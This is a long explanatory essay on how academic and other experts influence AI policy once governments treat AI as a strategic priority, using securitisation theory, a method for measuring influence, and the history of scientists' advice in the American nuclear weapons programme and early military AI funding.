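# The influence of academic experts on AI development once states treat it as a strategic priority

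## What counts as expert influence, and when is AI a strategic priority?

The influence of academic experts on artificial intelligence (AI) is the difference that researchers at universities and public research institutes make to which systems get built, what they are for and which rules apply to them. Academics founded the field in the 1950s and supplied most of its ideas for decades, but few of them now build its most capable systems. Smith (2026) summarises the latest five-yearly report of an international expert panel, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The panel found that a small number of American and Chinese actors dominate the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and that AI governance is increasingly framed as a matter of national security.

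A strategic priority is a technology that a government treats as decisive for national security or power and steers through security agencies or large programmes. The definition requires both because dozens of governments have published AI strategies, and a speech about the importance of AI commits a minister to very little. Scientists' position changes when the government starts steering, because it then has its own strong view about what the research is for.

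### Academics, company scientists and advisers

An academic expert is a researcher whose main employer is a university or public research institute. A company scientist works for a firm that builds or sells AI. An inside adviser has official access to secret information or to decision-makers, usually in return for discretion. An independent expert, academic or not, neither works for nor depends financially on the agency or company they are judging.

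These labels overlap because employment, access and funding are separate matters. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on controls over the weaponisation of AI, comes from researchers affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley. They are clearly academics, but they disclose support from the US Department of Defense and from an industrial alliance programme at their university. They therefore do not count as independent when they judge the Defense Department, though they may well when they judge another agency. The funding does not settle their conclusions, since they treat national security claims as contested political arguments.

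People also change category over a career. According to the notes in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Andrew Rogoyski, co-author of a paper on export controls for frontier AI, held senior posts in the cyber security industry and went on secondment to Britain's Cabinet Office, where he wrote the country's first cyber export strategy and contributed to new export controls. He now works at the University of Surrey. Such careers are common in AI because few people understand the systems well. Governments borrow these experts, and companies can offer them high salaries and the computing power needed to train and run models. It is therefore safer to classify the role a person held when a decision was made than to classify the person.

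### Six channels of influence

Experts can affect AI in at least six ways:

- Choosing research questions: a university laboratory decides to study why image-recognition systems fail, before any ministry or company has asked.
- Allocating funds: a panel of professors ranks grant proposals, and the agency pays for those at the top.
- Formal advice: a scientific council reports to a head of government on whether the country needs a national computing centre.
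- Testing systems: staff at CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, evaluate models that companies submit voluntarily.
- Public warning: Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for developers to pace their work on new models.
- Refusing to work: Anthropic declined to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

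The last two examples involve company leaders rather than academics, partly because a refusal has force only when the state cannot easily replace whoever refuses, and it can usually replace a professor. The six channels also operate at different times. A choice of research question can shape policy years before any official knows there is a decision to make, so it is the hardest channel to observe. Testing comes late, when the system already exists and its developer wants to sell it.

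### Securitisation and the closing of debate

Two bodies of theory in international relations suggest opposite effects on these channels once security becomes a concern. *Security* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998) sets out the theory of securitisation, the political act of presenting an issue as a security threat, which justifies removing it from ordinary debate.

Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes the steps of securitization. Someone with authority, such as a minister, declares that something with a claim to survival, typically the state, faces a threat to its existence. This declaration is only a "securitizing move" until an audience accepts it, which may be the public or only other members of the elite. Acceptance then licenses measures that normal rules would forbid. The theory sets aside the objective size of the danger. For example, traffic kills more people each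 year than terrorism, but only terrorism has been used to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes this process in American AI policy. Once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they treat choices that had several legitimate answers as yes-or-no questions of national survival. The major AI companies used the same language in their submissions to the federal government on its AI Action Plan, so securitising moves do not come only from officials. Scientists who warn that AI could escape human control arguably make one too, but they present the technology itself, rather than a foreign rival, as the threat. An audience can accept one move and reject the other. For example, President Trump has promised that America will lead the world in AI and called warnings about the technology a "hoax", according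 to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

Outside scientists influence policy mainly by publishing, arguing openly and getting legislators' attention, all of which are part of ordinary politics. If AI leaves ordinary politics, these methods would become less effective. Decisions would pass to a smaller circle, and the experts who remained in it would be inside advisers working on the government's terms. Davutoğlu expects something similar in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*, arguing that integration with security agencies tends to bring executive coordination, classified evaluation and less transparency. Her article is an opinion piece and does not measure this tendency.

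The theory is hard to apply because nobody has said precisely when an audience has accepted a threat. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the literature, reports that even Wæver thinks the concept of audience needs a better definition. It cites the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair won Parliament's formal consent but not the public's moral support. Some later scholars have also dropped the sharp line between normal and exceptional politics and study routine practices instead. That approach seems better for AI, because a classified contract or a restricted test can close a discussion to outsiders without anyone declaring an emergency.

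### Epistemic communities and the need for specialists

An epistemic community is a network of specialists whom policymakers consult when uncertain. The standard definition comes from Haas (1992), the introduction to a special issue of *International Organization*. Members have recognised expertise in a field and a claim to knowledge that policymakers need. They also share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

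Experts gain influence because officials facing a technical problem may not know which outcome would serve their own country, let alone how to reach it. Officials turn to specialists, who explain causes and consequences and so help to define the national interest itself. Members of the community then take posts in ministries and advisory bodies, which makes their influence last. Haas adds that officials often fail to notice the limits of their understanding until a crisis or shock sends them looking for help. If this account is right, a government that makes AI a strategic priority while the technology changes faster than its staff can follow will need specialists more than before. AI has certainly been hard to predict, and the expert panel that Smith summarises says few people foresaw, even five years ago, where it would be today.

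Several qualifications in Haas's essay matter for AI. The specialists need not be academics, or even natural scientists, so a ministry can get the knowledge it needs from company engineers. Cross (2013) complained in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research on the concept had nevertheless covered only groups of scientists. A discipline is not in itself an epistemic community, since its members may share methods and still disagree about causes and values. AI researchers, for example, disagree in public about how dangerous their systems are. Haas observed that where experts split into camps, politics tends to settle the issue. He also noted from earlier studies that cooperation between officials and specialists across borders waned as an issue became a matter of high politics, which brings his account somewhat closer to the rival prediction.

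If a government learned that a rival state had trained a far stronger AI model, securitisation theory implies that ministers would restrict discussion and stop listening to critics. Haas's work implies that they would consult people who could explain what the model does. Both could happen at once if ministers consulted only people with security clearances or people at AI companies. Specialists overall would then gain influence, while academics outside government would lose it. Judging expert influence therefore requires knowing who the experts are and what officials ask them, as well as how many are consulted.

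Officials may ask experts about a programme's ends, meaning what it is for, or its means, meaning how it is carried out. Haas contrasted organisation theorists, who presume that leaders will defer to anyone who can give credible technical advice, with scholars of politics, who presume that leaders heed only advice that serves ends they already have or widens their coalition. On the political view, an expert may have great influence over the design of a military AI system and none over whether to build it.

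### A test that separates influence from presence

In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, Dür (2008) uses a definition of influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens. By this definition, the many committee seats that experts hold are not enough to show influence. Dür wrote about lobby groups, but the reasoning also applies to scientists. To test whether experts had influence, we need to know what they wanted, what was decided, and what would have happened without them.

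Suppose a ministry has 100 million to spend on AI, and a committee of ten professors wants 60 million of it spent on computers that universities can use. The ministry's draft budget, which officials wrote before the committee first met, gives universities 20 million and military projects the rest. After a year of meetings, the final budget gives universities 30 million. The professors wanted an increase of 40 million and universities got 10 million, so the committee won at most a quarter of the increase it wanted. It may have won less, because a university lobby or a friendly legislator may have secured the extra money instead.

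The committee's year of meetings could have gone with quite different facts:

| Professors wanted | Without them | Decided | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 20 million | 30 million | Some influence: a quarter of the distance |
| 60 million | 30 million | 30 million | Presence without influence |
| 60 million | 60 million | 60 million | Complete success, no influence |
| 60 million | 5 million | 20 million | Influence that looks like failure |

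In the last row, the finance department had planned to cut the university share to 5 million, but the committee stopped it. An observer who compared only the first draft with the final budget would see 20 million in both and conclude that the professors had achieved nothing. Dür warns against this error, because a group that prevents a worse outcome has had influence even if the result disappoints it. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that verdicts on a group's success differ depending on whether researchers account for the reversion point, the outcome if no decision is made. Groups may also get what they want with hardly any lobbying, a possibility that *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) examined by surveying interest-group leaders in eight European polities.

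The middle question of the test is the hardest to answer because nobody can observe the budget that the ministry would have passed without the committee. Haas recommended tracing what the experts did at each stage, looking for credible alternatives that their influence ruled out, and comparing countries where experts were active with countries where they were not. Early drafts and minutes are more helpful than testimony, because lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate or play down their effect, and officials like to say that nobody sways them. Dür notes that in European trade policy, campaign groups and business each complain about the other's power. Influence exercised in secret also leaves few traces, so a researcher may wrongly conclude that there was none.

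Suppose, finally, that the professors also persuaded the ministry to use a cheaper chip in its military projects. That would be real influence over the ministry's means, but how much it should count depends on what the professors wanted. Dür discusses an oil-shipping forum that blocked a European compensation fund for pollution damage. A case study rated the forum as not very influential because it had affected only "technical questions", but Dür reasonably objects that the forum got what it wanted. A scientist who wanted a safer weapon design and got one has likewise succeeded, but one who wanted the weapon abandoned has not changed the ministry's end by getting a safer design.

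### From strategy papers to direct control

States can be involved in a technology to different degrees. A government may only publish a strategy, though China's 2017 national AI plan shows that such a document can also announce a large programme. It may pay for research and computers, as the United States does through the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science. Procurement goes further, since a defence ministry that buys models can bargain over how they work and what they may do. A government is more involved still when it has powers over the product itself, such as requiring tests or delaying a release. The highest degree of involvement is directing or owning the company. This order is rough, and a government can be deeply involved without treating AI as a security matter, for example by spending heavily on AI for schools and hospitals.

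The Cairo Review's 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides the upper part of this scale into stages. Governments first seek visibility through reporting and evaluation. They then move to conditional permission, which gives officials a say over training and release, and later to operational integration, with classified development and priority for state needs. Nationalisation comes last, if at all. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses its title phrase to mean the gradual tightening of such controls. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* uses "soft" nationalisation to mean equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships.

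The two usages diverge because ownership and control do not always go together. Observer's *Nvidia's Governance Gaps* (2026) counts $30.8 billion that American agencies have committed to 49 equity and similar deals since January 2025. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) describes the government's stakes as bids for control. But the best-known stake, 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, came without a board seat or a right to information, and the government agreed to vote with the board. The government can also exert control without ownership. In June 2026 it directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, in which the government appears to have held no shares.

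On this scale, American AI in December 2026 is well past funding and procurement and roughly at conditional permission, with parts of military work already at operational integration. The formal rules lag behind practice. An executive order of mid-2026 rejected licensing and set up a voluntary route for the government to see models before release, but The Cairo Review reports that executives now regard early access as expected of them. Coordination has moved closer to the president through the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI ("super intelligence" is the administration's official word for AI). ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reported its creation on 4 October. There are also signs of interest in more direct control. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production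 Act*, relaying a Washington Post report from anonymous sources, says defence officials discussed using a 1950 emergency production law as leverage to restore Jensen Huang as head of the chipmaker Nvidia. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place. China's government has more power over its firms, but in The Cairo Review's reading it prefers to steer the leading laboratories rather than seize them, since a takeover could drive away the researchers who make them valuable.

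## What happened to scientists' influence in the American nuclear weapons programme?

The American nuclear weapons programme went from a small research grant to direct military control in three years, far faster than AI has moved along the same scale. Scientists proposed the programme and helped hand it to the Army, and some of them later tried to stop what it produced. Most of the papers are now public, including those in which the scientists disagreed with each other, so we can apply the test of influence to each decision.

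### From Einstein's letter to Army control

In the summer of 1939 the Hungarian émigré physicists Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner drafted a letter to President Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign. In it Einstein warned that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb and urged the government to secure uranium and support research. Roosevelt received it on 11 October, and ten days later the Advisory Committee on Uranium held its first meeting. Its members were Lyman Briggs, who directed a government laboratory, and two ordnance officers. One officer doubted that a bomb was possible but agreed to spend $6,000 on uranium and graphite for experiments at Columbia University.

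The letter won the government's attention, which fits Haas's picture of specialists alerting officials to something they could not have seen for themselves. But it brought in little money, and federal research bodies spent only $468,000 on atomic energy in the year to June 1941. British research had a larger effect. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need as little as one to ten kilograms of uranium-235, when most physicists had assumed many tons. A British committee concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible in about two years. Briggs locked the British papers in a safe, and the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from England to find out why nobody was acting on them. The British findings would probably still have reached Washington if Einstein had never signed the letter, so it seems to have given the Americans no more than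 a modest head start.

Physicists lost their say over the programme's aims almost a year before the Army took it over. In June 1940 a new National Defense Research Committee under the engineer Vannevar Bush absorbed the uranium committee. For security reasons it appointed no foreign-born scientists to the uranium committee, so the scientists who had raised the alarm lost their places. It also banned publication of fission research, which physicists had already begun to withhold voluntarily. In October 1941 Roosevelt restricted policy questions to six people, none of whom worked in a laboratory: himself, the vice president, the secretary of war, the Army's chief of staff, Bush, and James Conant, a chemist who was president of Harvard.

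Bush and Conant wanted the Army to take over because the work now needed factories and scarce materials. The Army was to pay $53 million of an $85 million programme for 1942–43. Roosevelt approved the change in June 1942, and in September General Leslie Groves became director of the Manhattan Project. A committee of leading scientists under Conant remained as an advisory body but became inactive, while Bush and Conant kept a seat on the small committee that supervised Groves. By Dür's definition this was successful expert influence, since Bush and Conant got what they asked for, but the change reduced the influence of nearly every other scientist on the project.

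### Advice on using the bomb

Germany surrendered in May 1945, removing the reason many of the scientists had for building the bomb. That month Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, set up an Interim Committee to advise on wartime use and post-war policy. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, its members included Bush and Conant, and a Scientific Panel of four physicists advised it: Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory. The committee also heard from executives of DuPont, Westinghouse and two other companies. On 1 June it concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

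Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory learned of this from Compton and formed a committee of their own under the physicist James Franck. On 11 June, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed that America first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. It left open using the bomb against Japan later if the United Nations and the American public approved.

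The Franck Report's case against a surprise atomic attack on Japan was mostly strategic. The basic physics was common knowledge, so secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most. A surprise attack would destroy the trust that any international agreement needed. If agreement was impossible, the report argued, America had even more reason to wait, because five or six more years of production would give it a substantial stockpile before its rivals began in earnest. The report estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the report.

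The Scientific Panel reached the opposite conclusion on 16 June. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, acknowledged that their colleagues disagreed, but could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems. Franck's group had said much the same about itself but gave political advice anyway, arguing that its members knew of a danger the public had never heard about.

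Most scientists at Chicago seem to have been closer to Franck's view. The laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, polled 150 of them and found that 15 per cent favoured using the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender with the fewest Allied deaths. Another 46 per cent wanted a military demonstration in Japan, with full use if surrender did not follow, and 37 per cent wanted only a demonstration, either in the United States or in public. The 46 per cent figure is hard to interpret because a military demonstration in Japan could have meant an attack on an actual target.

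The government did what the Panel endorsed, but the endorsement was probably unnecessary, because the Interim Committee had recommended use without warning two weeks before the Panel reported. The Panel achieved little when it asked for more than officials already planned. Its first recommendation was that the United States tell Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it and invite their suggestions for cooperation. The committee reduced this to a mention at the Potsdam conference in July, where Truman told Stalin only that America had a new weapon of unusual force. The Panel's four members never made a joint objection, which might have been harder to ignore.

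### How the chain of command handled dissent

Franck took his report to Washington on 12 June. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), one of Stimson's aides falsely told Franck that the secretary was out of town, so he left the report with an assistant. Compton attached a note criticising the committee for ignoring the lives that using the bomb might save. Historians do not know whether Stimson ever read the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of it, later recalled the feeling of living behind "a kind of soundproof wall".

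Szilard then tried to reach the president directly. His first draft, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President* (1945), asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the current phase of the war, and 59 people at Chicago signed it. He softened it to attract more support, and 70 people at Chicago, including Szilard, signed the final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). They accepted that the bomb might be an effective weapon but asked Truman not to use it unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them.

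Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), it went from Szilard to Compton, then to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves, who held it until August. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Many people at the project's Oak Ridge site were willing to sign, but the military stopped the petition from circulating there because it implied that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate it, arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Compartmentalisation, the rule that each worker knew only what the job required, had already limited how many people could sign.

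The signers got part of what they wanted, but not through any influence of their own. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan did not accept them before the bombing. The petition cannot have prompted the declaration, because the Army still had it when the declaration was issued. The declaration also did not mention the atomic bomb.

Officials limited the scientists' influence through delay, classification and control over who could speak to whom, without having to answer their arguments. Some senior scientists helped them do this. A military censor also edited the Franck Report. The report had said that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone". He changed this to refer to considerations of military tactics, which turned a claim about who should decide into a milder one about what to consider.

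Groves later looked for evidence that Szilard had broken secrecy rules and found none. The less famous signers of Szilard's petition had less protection. Undated lists in the Army's files label the signers "Important" or "Not Important" and often record when they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the lists' details, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate, which is plausible but unproven. Few signers continued in weapons work, though some had moral objections to it and would have left anyway.

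### The fight over civilian control

The scientists had much more influence in the autumn of 1945, when the decision belonged to Congress. In October, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that the War Department had drafted. It would have given a part-time commission wide powers over atomic research, allowed serving officers to run it and set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. May's committee held one day of hearings and was ready to end them there.

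Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported the bill, but many younger scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos thought it would keep the Army in charge and cripple research. They formed associations at each site, united them in a national federation, and went to Washington to explain atomic energy to legislators and journalists. Rabinowitch and the physicist John Simpson argued in *Life* magazine that scientists had a duty to warn the public. After Japan's surrender, the Army's Manhattan District had reminded Szilard that wartime limits on releasing information still applied, but the scientists could oppose a published bill without revealing secrets. May had to reopen his hearings, and Szilard testified against the bill.

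Truman withdrew his support for the War Department's bill, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill. The resulting Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave control to five civilian commissioners. The scientists were not solely responsible for this outcome, since Truman's staff disliked a commission that the president could hardly control, and senators wanted a say over atomic policy. But the War Department's bill was close to passing until the scientists protested, and this is probably their clearest success in the history of the programme.

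The scientists won civilian management of the weapons programme, but their victory was limited. Congress made most information about atomic weapons and materials secret by default and gave the armed forces a formal liaison committee. The scientists' larger aim of international control failed when the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a plan at the United Nations.

### The hydrogen bomb

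The 1946 Act also gave scientists a statutory role, through a General Advisory Committee that the president appointed to advise the new Atomic Energy Commission. Oppenheimer chaired it. After the Soviet test of 1949, the commission asked the committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". In this bomb, a fission explosion would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap and designers could keep adding more, so only the means of delivery would limit the size of the explosion.

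None of the eight members who attended the October 1949 meeting of the General Advisory Committee supported a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb (General Advisory Committee, 1949). The committee judged that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but that only a full test could show whether a design worked. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, because it "might become a weapon of genocide" and existing atomic bombs could answer a Soviet attack. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wanted to make the renunciation conditional on a similar Soviet pledge. In the same report, the committee still urged more production of nuclear material and more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

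The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two over the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal told Truman that he, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, the only physicist among the commissioners, opposed developing it (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*). Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, a financier, wanted secret talks with Moscow first, followed by development if the talks failed and the Defense Department agreed. The commissioners acknowledged that they were going beyond the expert's usual concern with cost and feasibility. According to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to scientists doing the same, warning the defence secretary that suggesting strategic policy was outside scientists' jurisdiction.

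Other scientists argued for the bomb. Teller had worked on the idea since the war, and he and Lawrence lobbied officials and legislators for an urgent programme. Strauss wrote to Truman in November that America had to be as well armed as any possible enemy. McMahon, who had championed civilian control three years earlier, also pressed for a crash programme. Their main argument was that the Soviet Union would build the weapon whatever America did, so renouncing it would only give the Soviets a monopoly. The majority of Oppenheimer's committee replied that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one.

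The two sides mostly disagreed about Soviet intentions and the military value of a larger bomb, and physics could settle neither question. The technical judgements arguably favoured Teller. The advisers had said the bomb would probably work, and the commissioners accepted that Soviet scientists could probably build one in about the same time as American scientists could. A president who heard both judgements had an obvious reason to go ahead.

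On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books. He left the scale and pace to the commission and the Defense Department jointly, according to Foster's *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*. Truman complained that the military was "blitzing" him into it, but History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* suggests that he never had much doubt about the outcome. If so, the committee had almost no influence on the outcome, although it may have delayed the decision by some weeks.

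The committee had more influence over the programme's means than over its goals. It had recommended a project to produce neutrons, which could be used to make several nuclear materials, but the majority had insisted that the project should not be a step towards the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb. The government built large reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina and used them to make tritium for hydrogen bombs.

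Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design for the hydrogen bomb in 1951, and Oppenheimer dropped his opposition. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* attributes this largely to his belief that a Soviet bomb was now inevitable. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear device in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955, although the committee's majority had thought it far from certain that the Soviets would have one within ten years. Soviet physicists had started work before Truman's decision, which makes it less likely that they would have stopped if the United States had. An agreement may still have been possible, but nobody offered one.

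### The Oppenheimer case

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, now chaired by Strauss, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Its general manager, Nichols, who had passed Szilard's petition up to Groves, signed the letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's ties to communist friends and relatives before and during the war, which officials had known about for years. Nichols also accused him of continuing to oppose the hydrogen bomb after Truman decided to develop it, and of discouraging other scientists from working on it.

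A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case in the spring of 1954. Teller testified that he would feel safer with the country's vital interests in other hands. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and its majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. On 29 June, the day before his consultancy was due to end anyway, the commission voted four to one to uphold the result, with Smyth dissenting. Its majority relied on Oppenheimer's character and associations and denied that his advice on the bomb had counted against him. In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the process had been flawed.

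Nobody can neatly separate the official grounds for revoking Oppenheimer's clearance from the policy quarrel, because the same people were involved in both. Losing his clearance reduced his influence more than losing the argument had. The president rejected his advice in 1950, but Oppenheimer kept his post for another two years and continued to see secret documents. After he lost his clearance in 1954, he could still speak in public, but he no longer had inside knowledge of what the government was doing. Other advisers could see that persistent dissent might lose them their own clearances, though it is hard to measure how many kept quiet as a result.

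### The president's committee and JASON

Scientists were advising the White House again within four years. In November 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first two satellites, President Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee and made James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, his science adviser. About half of the studies by the committee's panels concerned national security. The committee ran no programmes, but it reported directly to Eisenhower, which made it hard for the Atomic Energy Commission or the Pentagon to control what he heard.

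This changed the advice Eisenhower received on nuclear testing. He had been getting much of it from Strauss, who opposed a test ban, and in June 1957 Lawrence and Teller told him that further tests would produce "clean" bombs with little fallout. In 1958 the new committee advised that a ban would be in America's interest. Western and Soviet experts then met in Geneva and agreed that a network of monitoring stations could detect most tests, and Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban. A voluntary halt to testing lasted from late 1958 until 1961. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground, where experts still disagreed about how well tests could be detected.

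The committee can claim some influence here, but Eisenhower already wanted a ban, fallout had alarmed the public, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made both governments keener to agree. The case fits the political view that leaders take advice when it suits them. So does President Kennedy's decision to go ahead with the Moon landing although the committee thought it too expensive.

Relations between the White House and the President's Science Advisory Committee worsened when members disagreed with the president in public. In 1970 Richard Garwin, a physicist on the committee, testified against the supersonic airliner that President Nixon wanted to fund, and Congress ended the funding the following year. Current and former members also criticised Nixon's plans for missile defence. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, shortly after his re-election.

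JASON is a group of academics, at first mostly physicists, who since 1960 have spent part of their summers on studies, many of them secret, for the Pentagon and other agencies. Members keep their university posts and choose their own successors. The agencies usually decide what JASON studies and can ignore its findings.

In 1966 JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advised the US government, concluded that bombing North Vietnam was not achieving its purpose. They proposed a barrier of electronic sensors to detect soldiers and supplies moving south, which they hoped would replace the bombing. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had a version of the sensor system built, but the bombing continued. When leaked documents revealed the scientists' role in 1971, protesters confronted several members at their universities.

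A later study was more successful. In 1995 JASON advised that the United States could keep its nuclear weapons reliable without test explosions, and President Clinton cited the work when he announced support for a complete test ban. The weapons laboratories had wanted to keep at least small tests, so outside technical advice probably made a difference. Clinton was also sympathetic to a ban, as Eisenhower had been.

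The White House committee had more access and a wider remit than JASON, but it depended on one man, the president. JASON has several customers, and when the Pentagon moved to end its contract in 2019, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons took it on. Discretion has surely helped JASON too. An agency can ignore a secret study it dislikes, whereas Garwin opposed Nixon in public testimony. Garwin belonged to both groups, so the scientists' temperaments don't fully explain the difference between them.

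### How far the comparison with AI goes

People who write about AI policy often turn to this history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. She notes the common objections that AI has uses across the economy, is hard to detect, and is developed largely outside the state. She replies that an analogy can be useful even when the cases differ, for instance by showing why a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software. This seems right, but she sampled only works that already used the nuclear comparison, so her review cannot show whether some other technology would be a better guide.

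For scientists' influence, the most important difference between the nuclear programme and AI development is who owns the technology. By 1943 the Army controlled the money, the factories and nearly all the relevant jobs, and from 1946 the government owned the nuclear material by law, so a physicist who objected could hardly take the work to a competitor. AI companies own their models, hire their own researchers and can refuse a government contract, so officials have to bargain with them. A dissenting AI researcher can change employers or publish, which Szilard could not legally do. But academics today may have less leverage than the physicists did. In 1949 the atomic energy commissioners doubted that an all-out programme could succeed unless leading scientists supported it, whereas a government can now get a better AI model from a company without asking a university.

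AI also differs from the hydrogen bomb in having civilian uses. Oppenheimer's committee could tell the president that the bomb had no known peaceful purpose, so giving it up would sacrifice nothing outside the military. Critics who want to stop a dangerous AI system must explain what will happen to its medical or commercial uses. A president could also accept or reject the hydrogen bomb in a single decision, whereas AI develops through a long series of decisions about training runs, contracts and releases, many of which never reach a president.

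AI differs less from nuclear weapons in how widely the knowledge has spread than it first appears. AI methods are widely known, but Franck's group made the same point about nuclear physics in 1945, and in 1949 the commissioners thought the principles of the hydrogen bomb were so well known that discussing them publicly would reveal no secrets. Rivals lacked uranium, plants and engineering experience. Hatz reports that several proposals for AI treat advanced chips as the modern equivalent of nuclear material. But chips are ordinary commercial goods that companies buy in large numbers, whereas Congress could place nuclear material under state ownership before any private industry had grown up around it.

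## Who directed AI research when the military paid for it?

The American military paid for most academic AI research from the early 1960s onwards, but it never took over the field as the Army had taken over the atomic bomb project. For about ten years, academics spent the money largely as they liked. Officials then began to ask for military relevance and measurable results, and by 1983 they were choosing which machines the research should lead to.

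### Money without instructions

Private funders supported the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched AI as a field. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 and companies paid for their own researchers to attend. Private interest did not last. IBM had employed some of the pioneers, but an internal report of about 1960 argued against broad support for AI. Technics History's *Extending Interactivity* (2019) describes the Defense Department as a scientist's best bet for funding in the 1950s, because the National Institutes of Health and the new National Science Foundation had small budgets. The Air Force was already funding Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose 1956 program Logic Theorist proved theorems in logic.

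Military funding grew much larger under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). On 1 October 1962 he became the first director of the Information Processing Techniques Office at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972). History of Information's *Licklider at the Information Processing Techniques Office* puts his initial budget at $10 million a year. As Kita (2003) explains in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, the office existed to help create a flexible military command and control system, but Licklider emphasised time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. In a 1960 paper he had argued for a close partnership between people and computers, so the Pentagon was now paying for a programme he had wanted as an academic. He told his superiors, apparently sincerely, that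 AI was essential to advanced command systems.

Living Internet's *IPTO* says the office funded thirteen research groups, giving each thirty to forty times the money of a normal grant and complete discretion over how to use it. Most of the AI money went to MIT, the Carnegie Institute of Technology (later Carnegie Mellon University), Stanford and, from 1966, the Stanford Research Institute. MIT's Project MAC spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) quotes Newell, who worked at Carnegie, recalling ARPA's grants in the 1960s: "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with."

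The officials who funded the research came from the same small community as the researchers. Directors of the office recruited their successors and staff by invitation, and they could approve a proposal within weeks. Licklider helped his former MIT colleague Robert Fano develop the proposal for Project MAC, then apparently reviewed it without outside advice. He later returned to MIT to run the project. This would now look like a conflict of interest, but Roland and Shiman report few complaints about the arrangement and no accusations that the directors were enriching themselves.

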